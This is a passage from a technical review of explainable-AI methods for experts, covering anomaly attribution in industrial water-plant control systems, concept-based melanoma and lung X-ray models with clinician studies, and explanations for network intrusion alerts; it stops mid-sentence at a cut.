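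Every method had more trouble locating small manipulations than large ones, which people can more easily spot unaided. Attacks on several components at once were also harder to locate: LEMNA's score with the CNN was 0.070 for single-component attacks and 0.252 for multi-component attacks. An attacker can also make tampering harder to locate by changing a sensor's value slowly. In five simulated cases, the CNN took about six times as long to detect a slow drift as a sudden jump to the same value, and LEMNA's score rose from 0.117 for the jump to 0.551 for the drift, no better than a random order.

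Since raw error worked best for sensors and the other methods for continuous actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them:

$$s = s_{\text{error}} + \beta\,(s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}})$$

They set β to 1 for sensors and gave the two attribution methods more weight for actuators, where β of around 2.5 worked best. On average, the combination beat every individual method, including at the moment of a live alarm, and it did best when computed 25 to 50 seconds later. By their rough estimates for the LSTM detector on SWaT, a list of the ten most suspicious components omits the tampered one about 40% of the time with raw error and about 20% with the combination. However, the combination is not model-agnostic, because computing saliency maps requires access to the detector's internals.

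Locating the tampered component remains difficult with newer methods. In 10 of the first 24 SWaT attacks listed in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), no tampered component ranked in the top three.

### What seven practitioners thought of imperfect lists

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems. They showed participants a sample alarm for SWaT that listed components with their current values and anomaly scores. Participants rated how useful such a list would be at various lengths and error rates, from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The figures in brackets are the share of attacks in which the list would omit the tampered component.

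| Components shown | Highest miss rate | Middle miss rate | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | – | – | 2.43 (0%) |

The survey used an earlier version of the SWaT data with 34 components. The first column roughly matches the results from raw error, and the middle column roughly matches those from the combined method. So the best available attribution scored between 2 and 3.14, and the researchers conclude that practitioners would find it moderately useful.

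Fung and colleagues also conclude that practitioners prefer lists of 10 to 20 components. The ratings support this less clearly than they appear to, because the longer lists also had lower miss rates. At the same miss rate of 10%, lists of five components scored 4.14 and lists of twenty scored 3.14. This may reflect a real preference for short lists, or it may be an effect of the questionnaire, since 10% was the lowest of the three miss rates offered for five components but the middle one for twenty. The participants clearly disliked both high miss rates and lists of every component.

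Most of the seven worked in security or engineering, and only one had "operator" in their job title. They rated imaginary output and did not use it to diagnose anything, but their comments about their work are still informative. Three complained that false alarms sent people on "wild goose chases". Two said alerts came with too little data and context to trace the cause. They expected to use attributions as a starting point, for example to choose which tests to run or which page of the runbook (the plant's written response procedures) to consult.

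A later, larger study supports the focus on diagnosis. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners and found that they often struggled with tasks beyond detection, such as working out what an alarm meant. Low trust in vendors' technology was one barrier to using AI at all, and the researchers suggest pilot projects that let practitioners try a tool and see how it works.

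Experts quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* likewise consider finding the cause as important as detecting the anomaly. The article covers a University of Bristol project that applied SHAP, LIME and two other generic methods to a pair of SWaT detectors. Between them, the detectors caught 40 of the 41 attacks. One outside expert says such explanations improve operators' decisions, but the article's figures measure only detection. As the results above show, a detector can detect attacks well while its explanations point to the wrong component.

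### Building in knowledge of the plant

Even a correct attribution can leave the operator without enough information to act. If the level sensor LIT101 is at the top of the list, its reading may be false, in which case the operator should ignore it and measure the level some other way. But the reading may also be true and the tank about to overflow, in which case the operator should stop the inflow.

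Physical equations can help to separate the two. For a tank with base area *A*, the level *h* has to follow the flows in and out:

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose the tank's base is 2 m², and the meters show 3 m³ per hour entering and 1 m³ per hour leaving. The level should then rise by 1 metre per hour. If LIT101 shows that rise, the readings agree and the tank is probably filling. If LIT101 shows a steady level, at least one of the three instruments is wrong or the tank is leaking. The equation alone is not enough to identify the cause, but a second equation that uses one of the same instruments, such as one relating the inlet valve's position to the inlet flow, may narrow the possibilities.

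Physics-based detectors raise an alarm when the readings break equations like this one. According to Fung and colleagues, they work best in systems that follow physical laws closely, such as power grids and moving robots, and they reduce the need for a separate attribution step. But someone has to understand the plant well enough to write the equations. The comparison of attribution methods assumed that operators lack that knowledge, and its seven participants were not asked to try a physics-based alternative.

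Rule-based detectors use looser statements about normal operation, often called invariants, such as "if the valve is open, there is flow". Engineers can write these rules, or software can extract them from data. A broken rule gives the operator a relationship to check instead of a single component. This approach has seen the most practical use, since all seven survey participants had experience with rule-based detection. Their complaints about false alarms and missing context suggest that rules alone are not enough, although the survey did not compare rule-based explanations with attributions.

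#### Pairs of components

Another approach keeps the existing detector and looks for pairs of components that matter together. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, do this with a factorization machine, a type of model originally developed for recommending products. As with LIME, their software fits a simpler model to the detector's output on randomly altered readings:

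$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Each component has its own weight *w* and a short list of numbers *v*. Multiplying two components' lists together gives the strength of their interaction. The factorization machine therefore shows combined effects, unlike SHAP in the login example. When an attacker tampered with two chemical sensors, AIT402 and AIT502, both had large individual weights, and their interaction also stood out.

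The factorization machine's advantage over SHAP depends on the attack. For SWaT attacks on several components, it had an AvgRank of 0.154 against SHAP's 0.189, which means about two fewer checks for the operator. It ranked the tampered component first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP. These figures come from only eight detected attacks. Over all SWaT attacks, SHAP did better, with an AvgRank of 0.291 (about 15 checks) against 0.341 (about 17). On WADI's single-component attacks, SHAP ranked the tampered component first 71% of the time and the factorization machine 53% to 56%, but the factorization machine had the better average rank.

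This method assumes that pairs matter, but it learns which pairs from the detector and has no information about how the pipes connect. Like other methods, it also makes random changes that give on/off valves settings that don't exist. Avdalović and colleagues measured rankings but did not test the explanations with operators.

*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) goes further by following the dependencies between SWaT's components to show how an attack spreads. But the dependencies it models have no direction, so someone still needs to know the plant's control logic to tell cause from effect.

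#### Digital twins that write an explanation

A digital twin is a software model that runs alongside a plant and represents how the plant should behave. Several recent systems add a language model that turns the twin's findings into text.

Woo and colleagues build their twin from data. For each sensor and each combination of actuator states, the software groups past normal behaviour into typical patterns and records the range of each. A language model then describes the level, trend, variability and shape of the readings in these patterns in a sentence or two. When a new reading falls outside the normal ranges, the software calls the language model again to compare the reading with the descriptions and write a diagnosis.

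The researchers' worked example is an attack on an on/off actuator, the kind that ordinary attribution handles worst. The attacker forced valve MV101 open when it should have been closed, and the tank overflowed. The diagnosis describes an abnormal level in LIT101, rising and unstable, that is compatible with the current state of a second pump but not with those of MV101 and pump P101, which it lists as the main suspects. MV101 is the right answer, and an engineer can understand from the text why P101 is also listed. However, this is a single success that the researchers selected. They report how often the system detects attacks but not how often it identifies the right suspect, and no operators used the system.

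The same attack may also show how easily a symptom can be mistaken for its cause. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports far better root-cause results than the attribution studies, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.837. (This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the true cause, so 1 would mean the true cause always ranked first.) The paper describes SWaT's first attack as tampering with LIT101 and counts it as a success that the method identified LIT101. But this appears to be the attack in which, according to the log that Woo and colleagues cite, the attacker forced MV101 open. Unless the two papers number the attacks differently, the method identified the symptom and the paper counted it as the cause. The reported results are for benchmark data, not operators' diagnoses.

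Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, use hand-written rules to check that flow into a tank matches the change in its level, that opening a valve increases the flow, and that readings stay within bounds and do not change too fast. The twin raises an alarm only if violations are severe and persistent. A language model receives a list of the broken rules and has to cite them by number. In the published example, it cites one rule for a mismatch between flow and tank level and another for a mismatch with an actuator's state, and suggests a possible "integrity attack".

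The numbered rules make the text much easier to validate, because an engineer can look up each rule and check it against the readings. The final step, inferring an attack from the broken rules, has weaker support, because a leak together with a stuck valve could break the same rules. The engineer would then need a repair crew instead of an incident-response team. Kampourakis and colleagues judged the text themselves, without a quantitative measure or feedback from operators.

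Engineers can take many of the twin's rules from existing diagrams, control programs and alarm settings, and can reuse a rule wherever the plant has the same arrangement of tank and valve. On an industrial dataset called HAI, the twin raised only 20 false alarms over five test files, while a standard statistical detector raised more than 300. But the twin caught an average of 57% of the attacks per file, compared with the other detector's 98%. When the researchers applied the same rules to data from a water-distribution system, only about 13% of the time windows that the twin flagged were part of an attack, down from an average of 63%.

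A language model can also act as a second check on a detector. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026) gives a general-purpose model summaries of the sensor data and profiles of known faults. The model classified anomalies less accurately than the existing system. But it could reject implausible labels, validating the system's classifications with 91% precision, and it could propose names for new kinds of anomaly. This directly addresses the expert's validation task, though the system is not yet part of a live monitoring screen.

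### Recommendation first

Practitioners did comment on generated text in a related setting, a machine that crushes ore between two rollers. Optimisation software recommends a pressure and a speed for the machine. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) use SHAP values to explain why a recommendation has changed, and a language model turns the values into text.

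Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine gave informal feedback. They found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but they consistently skipped the detailed breakdown of attributions and looked for the recommendation. The raw SHAP values did not help people unfamiliar with the method, and one reviewer said the section explaining them was unclear. The reviewers also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar", and speeds given as percentages of the maximum rather than in raw units.

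The researchers removed the raw values and put a one-sentence summary first. In their example, the software recommends lowering the pressure by 3 bar. In the text, the operator's request for a slightly coarser product accounts for a reduction of about 3.5 bar, and coarser incoming ore adds back about 0.5 bar. These are still SHAP values that sum to the total change, but each now has the units of the control the operator will adjust and a reason in terms of the ore. Because there were only three reviewers and their decisions weren't measured, this is evidence about what practitioners want to read and doesn't show whether they choose better settings.

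The lesson is harder to apply to alarms, because an anomaly detector produces only a score and somebody has to supply the action. Optimisation software already produces a recommendation, so the explanation only has to put it at the top. A plant could link each component to the relevant page of its runbook, which would fit how some survey participants expected to use attributions. But an instruction based only on the component with the largest error would send the operator to the wrong component more than 60% of the time, and it would look more authoritative than the list it replaced.

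## Melanoma: a model that names the signs dermatologists look for

Image models take pixels as input instead of named measurements or sensors, so their usual generic explanation is a heatmap over the image. Skin cancer diagnosis is a good test of what a heatmap leaves out. Melanoma causes most skin-cancer deaths and is hard to tell from a nevus (an ordinary mole) in its early stages. Dermatologists examine suspicious moles under magnification (dermoscopy) for a set of named signs.

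However, research on skin cancer AI relies heavily on heatmaps. In *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) found 26 papers that used explanations. Seventeen gave explanations as images, most often Grad-CAM heatmaps, and eight as text based on dermatologists' concepts.

### Where the model looked, but not what it saw

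The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one learned visual pattern appears at each position. The method that *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced weights each grid by its influence on the score for a diagnosis and adds the grids together:

$$M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

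Here *A*ᵏ is the grid for pattern *k*, *y* is the melanoma score and *Z* is the number of positions in the grid. The weight α measures how much the score would rise, on average, if the pattern were slightly stronger. The heatmap *M* is bright where influential patterns appear.

Adding the grids together leaves a single number for each position, with no record of which patterns produced it. A bright patch could come from grey pigment, which is a sign of melanoma, or from a ruler in the photograph.

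*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an interpretability gap in heatmaps, which show the location of a region but not why it matters. In the paper's example, a system diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of the lesion. A dermatologist who finds a genuine sign of melanoma there will assume that the system used it. This is a form of confirmation bias, because the dermatologist supplies the reason and attributes it to the system. If the region contains no recognisable sign, the dermatologist cannot tell what the diagnosis is based on. If it contains both a genuine sign and a surgeon's pen mark, the dermatologist cannot tell which one mattered.

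### Replace the model, test it or explain it anyway

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to post-hoc explanation, the practice of explaining an opaque model after the fact. She argues that an explanation that reproduced the model's calculations exactly would make the original model unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten.

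Rudin gives an example of an explanation that has high fidelity, meaning it matches the model's predictions, but misrepresents how the model makes them. The model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. An explanation based on race could therefore reproduce most of the predictions, although the model never uses race. Rudin also objects that heatmaps show which region of an image a model uses but not how the model uses it. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Papers tend to include only the heatmap for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

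Rudin wants developers to build models that people can follow directly, and she argues that this does not usually reduce accuracy. Her strongest evidence comes from data in tables. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, competing algorithms differed by at most 1%, and interpretable results helped the team correct errors in the data. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, which makes melanoma a hard test of her position.

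Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share her doubts about current explanations but draw a different conclusion. They think these methods are unlikely to give doctors the reassurance they want about individual patients, and they instead trust thorough testing on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere.

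Testing can show whether a model is good enough for a hospital to use, but not whether a particular flag a dermatologist sees is a mistake. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it undermines two purposes: making sure the model works in new settings, and getting good decisions from the clinician and the machine together. Testing on outside data directly serves the first purpose, so an explanation is justified only if it serves the second.

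*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds to critics who say that the benefits of post-hoc explanations are exaggerated because the explanations only approximate the model's reasoning. Rudin shows that a post-hoc explanation must be imperfect, but an imperfect explanation might still help doctors make better decisions, and only experiments on their decisions can settle whether it does.

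### From annotated images to a diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues try to close the interpretability gap by building the dermatologist's vocabulary into the model. They proceeded as follows:

1. They compiled ten signs of melanoma and eight of nevi from established sources, and a panel of dermatologists approved the list.
2. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They selected the signs in each image and outlined where they were. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the others annotated 200 to 300 lesions each.
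3. The researchers trained a network to predict the signs instead of the diagnosis. They also penalised it whenever its Grad-CAM heatmap for a sign did not match the dermatologists' outline.
4. A fixed rule turns the signs into a diagnosis. If the network detects at least two signs of melanoma, the diagnosis is melanoma.

The rule can be written as

$$\text{melanoma if } \sum_{c=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}[\,p_c > t\,] \ \ge\ 2$$

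where *p* is the network's score for sign *c* and *t* is the cutoff for detecting it. It resembles the seven-point checklist that dermatologists already use, which at its usual threshold also requires at least two signs.

Several signs come in pairs that point to opposite diagnoses.

| Sign of melanoma | Sign of a nevus |
|---|---|
| Radial lines around part of the edge | Radial lines around the whole edge |
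| Blood vessels of several shapes | Blood vessels of one shape |
| On palms and soles, parallel lines along the ridges | On palms and soles, parallel lines in the furrows |
| After surgery, pigment beyond the scar | After surgery, pigment only within the scar |

These pairs show why naming the sign can add so much to a heatmap. The ridges and furrows of a sole lie side by side, so a coarse heatmap would highlight much the same patch for either sign, even though only one suggests cancer.

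#### One lesion, worked through

Suppose the network produces the following scores for a mole on someone's back, and that any score above 0.5 counts as a detection. (The scores and the cutoff are invented for illustration.)

| Melanoma sign | Score | Detected? | Wording on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patterns | 0.84 | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Black dots near the edge | 0.58 | Yes | Some evidence |
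| Thick or branched lines | 0.21 | No | None |

Two signs are enough, so the system diagnoses melanoma. It adjusts its scores to better reflect how often the network is right, then describes those above 0.7 as "strong evidence". It also outlines the regions that most influenced each strongly supported sign, in this case only the grey patterns. Chanda and colleagues chose outlines because the dermatologists who advised them complained that a rainbow-coloured heatmap hid the lesion. The outlines still come from a Grad-CAM heatmap, to which the system adds the names of the signs.

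The dermatologist can check each sign. If there are no black dots near the edge, only one sign is left, and the system's own rule no longer gives melanoma. A heatmap with two bright patches can't be checked this way, because nobody can work out how the diagnosis would change if one patch were a mistake.

The names help less with deciding whether to remove the lesion. Dermatologists remove lesions they cannot call clearly benign, so they might remove this one whether it has one sign or two. Clinicians in the experiment could choose "nevus (leave in)", "nevus (excise)" or "melanoma", but the accuracy analysis combined the two nevus answers, so the published accuracy results cannot show whether explanations changed which moles the clinicians would have removed.

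#### How good the names are

The system reached a balanced accuracy of 81% on lesions it had not seen. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of nevi identified correctly. The same type of network, trained directly on the diagnosis, reached 80%. Unlike in the hardware-trojan study, using domain terms therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, although each figure has a margin of error of about five points.

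The researchers also compared the system's signs with those that clinicians chose for the same images. The overlap averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They describe this alignment as strong because the overlap between two clinicians looking at the same image was only 0.28. But the low overlap between clinicians mostly shows how much dermatologists disagree about signs, which limits how closely any system could match them.

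Many clinicians disagreed with the system's most common explanation for nevi, "melanoma simulator", which means a mole that looks like a melanoma but is not one. One annotator had chosen this label for most of the nevi, and the researchers had told all the annotators the correct diagnosis beforehand. The label uses dermatologists' language, but it mostly restates the diagnosis and gives the doctor no sign to look for.

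### More confidence, little more accuracy

In the second half of 2022, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, took part in an experiment. Each saw images of 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, with one image repeated. They diagnosed the lesions first unaided, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation.

| | Unaided | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
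|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis clearly improved accuracy. The explanation added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. With it, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. But the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12%, and their trust in the system's decisions rose by 18%.

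The clinicians became more confident without becoming measurably more accurate, so their trust was not well calibrated. They also agreed with the system's wrong answers more often, by 4.8 points. This increase was not significant, but its confidence interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the experiment cannot rule out a substantial rise in over-reliance. The wording about strong or weak evidence did not moderate trust. On a scale from 1 to 10, clinicians rated their trust in the system at an average of 6.95 when it was confident and 6.96 when it was not.

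Trust depended more on whether the system agreed with the clinician. It averaged 7.55 when their diagnoses matched and 4.8 when they differed. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if they had picked the same signs (correlation 0.23). That is reasonable if the clinician identifies signs reliably, but a clinician who misreads a lesion will be convinced by an explanation that makes the same mistake.

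Clinicians who took part in regular scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained most from the explanations. Those who rarely used dermoscopy had the best results with the plain AI diagnosis, and their accuracy fell most when the explanations appeared. The overall relationship with experience was weak, but it makes sense because a named sign helps only readers who can recognise it.

#### What the experiment compared

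The experiment compared an explanation with no explanation, not with a heatmap, so an ordinary heatmap might have raised trust just as much. The explanation also combined the name of the sign, an outline and a statement of confidence. To measure what the names contribute, researchers would need to show some clinicians the outlines alone and others the same outlines with names.

Another difficulty is that the phases ran in a fixed order, with explanations last. By then, most clinicians were seeing the same lesions, in the same order, for the third time. The phases were at least two weeks apart, and the researchers did not tell the clinicians that the images would return. Even so, practice with the task or growing familiarity with the system could have increased their confidence and trust without any explanation. Giving half of the clinicians the explanations before the plain diagnoses would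 have helped separate these effects.

### The eye-tracking experiment

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a significant gain in diagnostic accuracy. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions each, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Each dermatologist saw eight melanomas and eight nevi, so one more correct answer adds 6.25 percentage points, and the 2.8-point gain amounts to slightly less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

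The researchers suggest several reasons why this result differs from the earlier one:

- The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, whereas the earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust.
- The new network was more accurate, at 86.5% instead of 81%.
- The display included only the explanation with the highest confidence. The earlier one also listed signs with weak support, which may have confused people.

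All three are plausible, but there may be little difference to explain. The two gains differ by 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points by a rough calculation from the published sample sizes and P values, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The later experiment had the same fixed order. Its researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists recalled particular lesions, but it does not rule out a general effect of practice.

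The gain might also have come from dermatologists copying the network more often instead of judging better. The network was more accurate than they were, so copying it more often would probably have raised their scores. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, disagreements with the AI fell from 109 to 95 once the explanations appeared. Improving accuracy this way would be risky, because it works only while the network is more accurate than the doctor. On images from a clinic that had contributed no training data, the network's accuracy was only 76.9%.

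Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists looked more carefully when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation. When they agreed, their eyes paused on the screen an average of 14.2 times per case with the plain diagnosis and 16.7 times with explanations. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. The small increase with explanations may only mean that there was more on the screen to read.

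The network in the experiment with the better accuracy result had also changed in a way that made its explanations less faithful to its decisions. To train it on images without annotations, the researchers gave it separate outputs for the signs and the diagnosis. The two outputs share most of the network, but the signs no longer determine the diagnosis. A dermatologist who rejects a sign therefore cannot recount the signs to reach a new diagnosis, as was possible in the worked example.

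### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

The 2024 system belongs to a family called concept bottleneck models. Such a model has two stages:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first stage, *g*, predicts human-readable concepts from the input *x*, and the second, *f*, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this design on more than 36,000 knee X-rays, where it predicted arthritis severity about as accurately as ordinary networks. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same kind of data, with ten concepts that doctors can use to assess severity themselves.

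The design lets an expert correct the model in the middle of its reasoning, which is called an intervention. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray contains bone spurs, after which the model recalculates its answer with that concept fixed. Striking out the black dots in the melanoma example is the same kind of correction. If correct interventions improve the answers, that is evidence that the model uses its concepts as an expert would.

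However, the bottleneck can let through information beyond the named concepts, because most of these models pass on a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with handwritten digits. The model had two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and had to predict whether each digit was odd or even. The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about the answer. The model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its probabilities varied with how closely each digit resembled a four or a five, and the second stage learned to use those small differences.

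Missing concepts make this leakage worse. In another test, the correct answer was "yes" when at least two of three hidden quantities were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. A standard network given the true values of those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The concept model scored 0.999 because its scores for the two named concepts also carried information about the third quantity. A person reading its explanation could not tell that a third quantity mattered. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) concludes that leakage hides a model's reasoning from the people overseeing it, to a degree that depends on how much leaks.

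The obvious remedies for leakage help only partly. Mahinpei and colleagues still found it when they trained the concept stage before the second stage, added spare capacity for missing concepts, or forced the concept scores to be uncorrelated. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses "hard" models, which pass on only yes-or-no answers. The 2024 melanoma system is a hard model, and its second stage only counts signs, so that stage has little room for hidden information. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no concepts can carry more information than their names suggest.

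In the melanoma system, the annotations could also have introduced leakage, because the dermatologists knew which lesions were melanomas when they looked for signs. Someone who knows that a lesion is cancerous may well see grey patterns in a doubtful patch, so the network may have learned to report "grey patterns" when a lesion looks like a melanoma. The researchers revealed the diagnoses to avoid losing data to misdiagnosed lesions, which is sensible, but annotators who did not know the diagnoses would have allowed a stricter test of whether the network detects the signs it names.

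Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers have been too hostile to leakage. Concept lists are rarely complete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will lose accuracy. For example, a model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is not among its concepts. He therefore argues for tolerating "benign" leakage, provided training also makes the model answer correctly when an expert supplies all the concepts. He adds that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its list is incomplete.

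This argument is good on accuracy but weaker on checking a particular flag. A dermatologist who confirms both named signs may believe they have fully checked the diagnosis, although part of it came from information that no sign describes. If developers let the model use such information, the display should at least show the doctor how much of the score comes from the named signs.

### Lung cancer: concepts compared directly with heatmaps

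*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) presents XpertXAI, a concept bottleneck model for chest X-rays, and makes the comparison that the melanoma experiments lack. A radiologist chose 17 concepts for six labels: healthy, lung cancer and four other conditions. The five concepts for lung cancer include a mass, a nodule and an irregular hilum (the area where blood vessels and airways enter the lung). The explanation consists of the two highest-scoring concepts.

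These concepts took far less effort to obtain than the melanoma annotations. The radiologist listed them in about 20 minutes. Software then searched for matching phrases in the written reports for nearly 36,000 X-rays, ignoring negated mentions such as "no nodule". This method works when doctors have already described each image in words, as radiologists routinely do.

The researchers applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to a standard network trained on the same X-rays. The three methods often highlighted different pixels and often missed the areas radiologists had marked as diseased. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports a similar result from other research, in which heatmaps performed worse than human clinicians.

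A radiologist then scored the explanations for 40 X-rays with cancer and 20 healthy ones, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy X-ray and on most of those with cancer. The radiologist's only complaint was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules. On one X-ray with a mass at the hilum, LIME and Grad-CAM scored 0 and SHAP scored 1, while XpertXAI correctly named "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum".

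The comparison also included a system that learns its own concepts from radiology reports. It did well on the X-rays with cancer, often scoring 2 or 3, but it tended to report abnormalities in healthy lungs. Much of the advantage over heatmaps may therefore come from using clinical words at all, and the radiologist's choice of concepts may mainly reduce false findings.

The gap between 0 and 3 is large, but it measures expert alignment, not faithfulness. If the standard network really was relying on areas outside the lungs, a heatmap showing this was accurate and gave the radiologist a good reason to distrust the network, but it would still score 0. The healthy X-rays also give concepts an advantage, because "Unremarkable" is a complete explanation of a healthy lung, while a heatmap always has to highlight something.

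Only one radiologist scored the explanations. The paper calls both the person who grouped the concepts and the person who judged the explanations "our expert radiologist", so the judge may have helped design the winning system. Nobody measured whether the explanations changed a diagnosis.

Rafferty and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.866 for XpertXAI and 0.740 for the standard network, which would mean that the concepts improved accuracy, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the standard network's figures seem inconsistent. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found), and it cannot exceed the average of the two if all three figures are averaged across diseases in the same way. The standard network's precision of 0.555 and recall of 0.731 average only 0.643, which is below its reported F1 score. The researchers may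 have averaged the figures in different ways, but this is unclear.

Some of XpertXAI's concepts also add little because they restate the diagnosis. Its only concept for cardiomegaly is "Enlarged Heart", which is what the word means, and one of its concepts for pleural effusion is "Effusion". A radiologist would probably rate such an explanation as fully relevant, even though it gives no reason for the diagnosis. "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum" are more useful because each is a separate observation that the radiologist can check against the X-ray.

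## Network intrusion alerts: turning traffic features into an analyst's terms

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Most SOCs divide their analysts into three tiers. Tier 1 analysts judge how serious new alerts are, then dismiss them or pass them to Tier 2. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts they receive by combining records from several systems. Tier 3 analysts search for attacks that nobody has noticed, do forensic work and improve the detection rules.

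Tier 1 analysts receive far more alerts than they can examine. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which SOCs received an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignored 62% of them. At four minutes each, the remaining 1,450 or so would fill about twelve eight-hour shifts. An explanation for Tier 1 analysts therefore has to help within seconds.

In hospitals and water plants, the experts already knew the names of the model's inputs. Many intrusion detectors instead use flow statistics, which are numbers such as packet counts, durations and header settings that summarize the traffic between two points on a network. Analysts understand networks well, but they think in terms of scans, stolen passwords and leaked data, and few flow statistics correspond to these.

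### One failed login, five explanations

Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single line from a server's log. A server called host01 refused a remote login, recording a failed password for the invalid user "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. They describe what eight explanation methods would highlight in this line, including these five:

| Method | What it would highlight |
|---|---|
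| LIME | "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin" |
| SHAP | Numerical scores for "invalid user", "admin" and the address |
| LEMNA | The unusual "admin" credentials and the failures from this address |
| Grad-CAM | "admin" and the address, as marked segments of the line |
| xNIDS, a method for network detectors | Repeated attempts, an unusual user name and a rare address |

Most of this repeats the line, which the analyst can already read. Only the xNIDS entry adds something, and it would have to come from earlier traffic because a single line cannot show repeated attempts. As with the earlier login alarm, the facts that would settle the matter are in other records, so ranking the words in this line cannot supply them.

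Addresses beginning with 192.168 are for private networks, which none of the descriptions mentions. The attempt therefore probably came from inside the organisation, so blocking an outside attacker at the firewall would not help. The analyst should find the machine, which may be infected or may just be running a script with an old password.

Rastogi and colleagues offer a more helpful, domain-aware version of the explanation: the same address has tried to log in to several machines, "admin" is not a valid account on host01, and the activity matches a password-guessing campaign in outside threat reports. An analyst can check the first two statements and use them at once. The third is doubtful if the match depends on the address, because many organisations use the same private addresses internally. An analyst should ask where that claim came from before accepting it.

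Flow statistics are harder to interpret than log text. Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed ten people at one Norwegian SOC two alerts about reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes machines for weaknesses. One came from Suricata, a widely used tool that matches traffic against hand-written signatures. Its title was "Reconnaissance with nmap's SYN SCAN" (nmap is a scanning program), and its rule looked for more than 50 connection requests from one address within a second. The other came from a neural network, with these three features at the top of its SHAP explanation:

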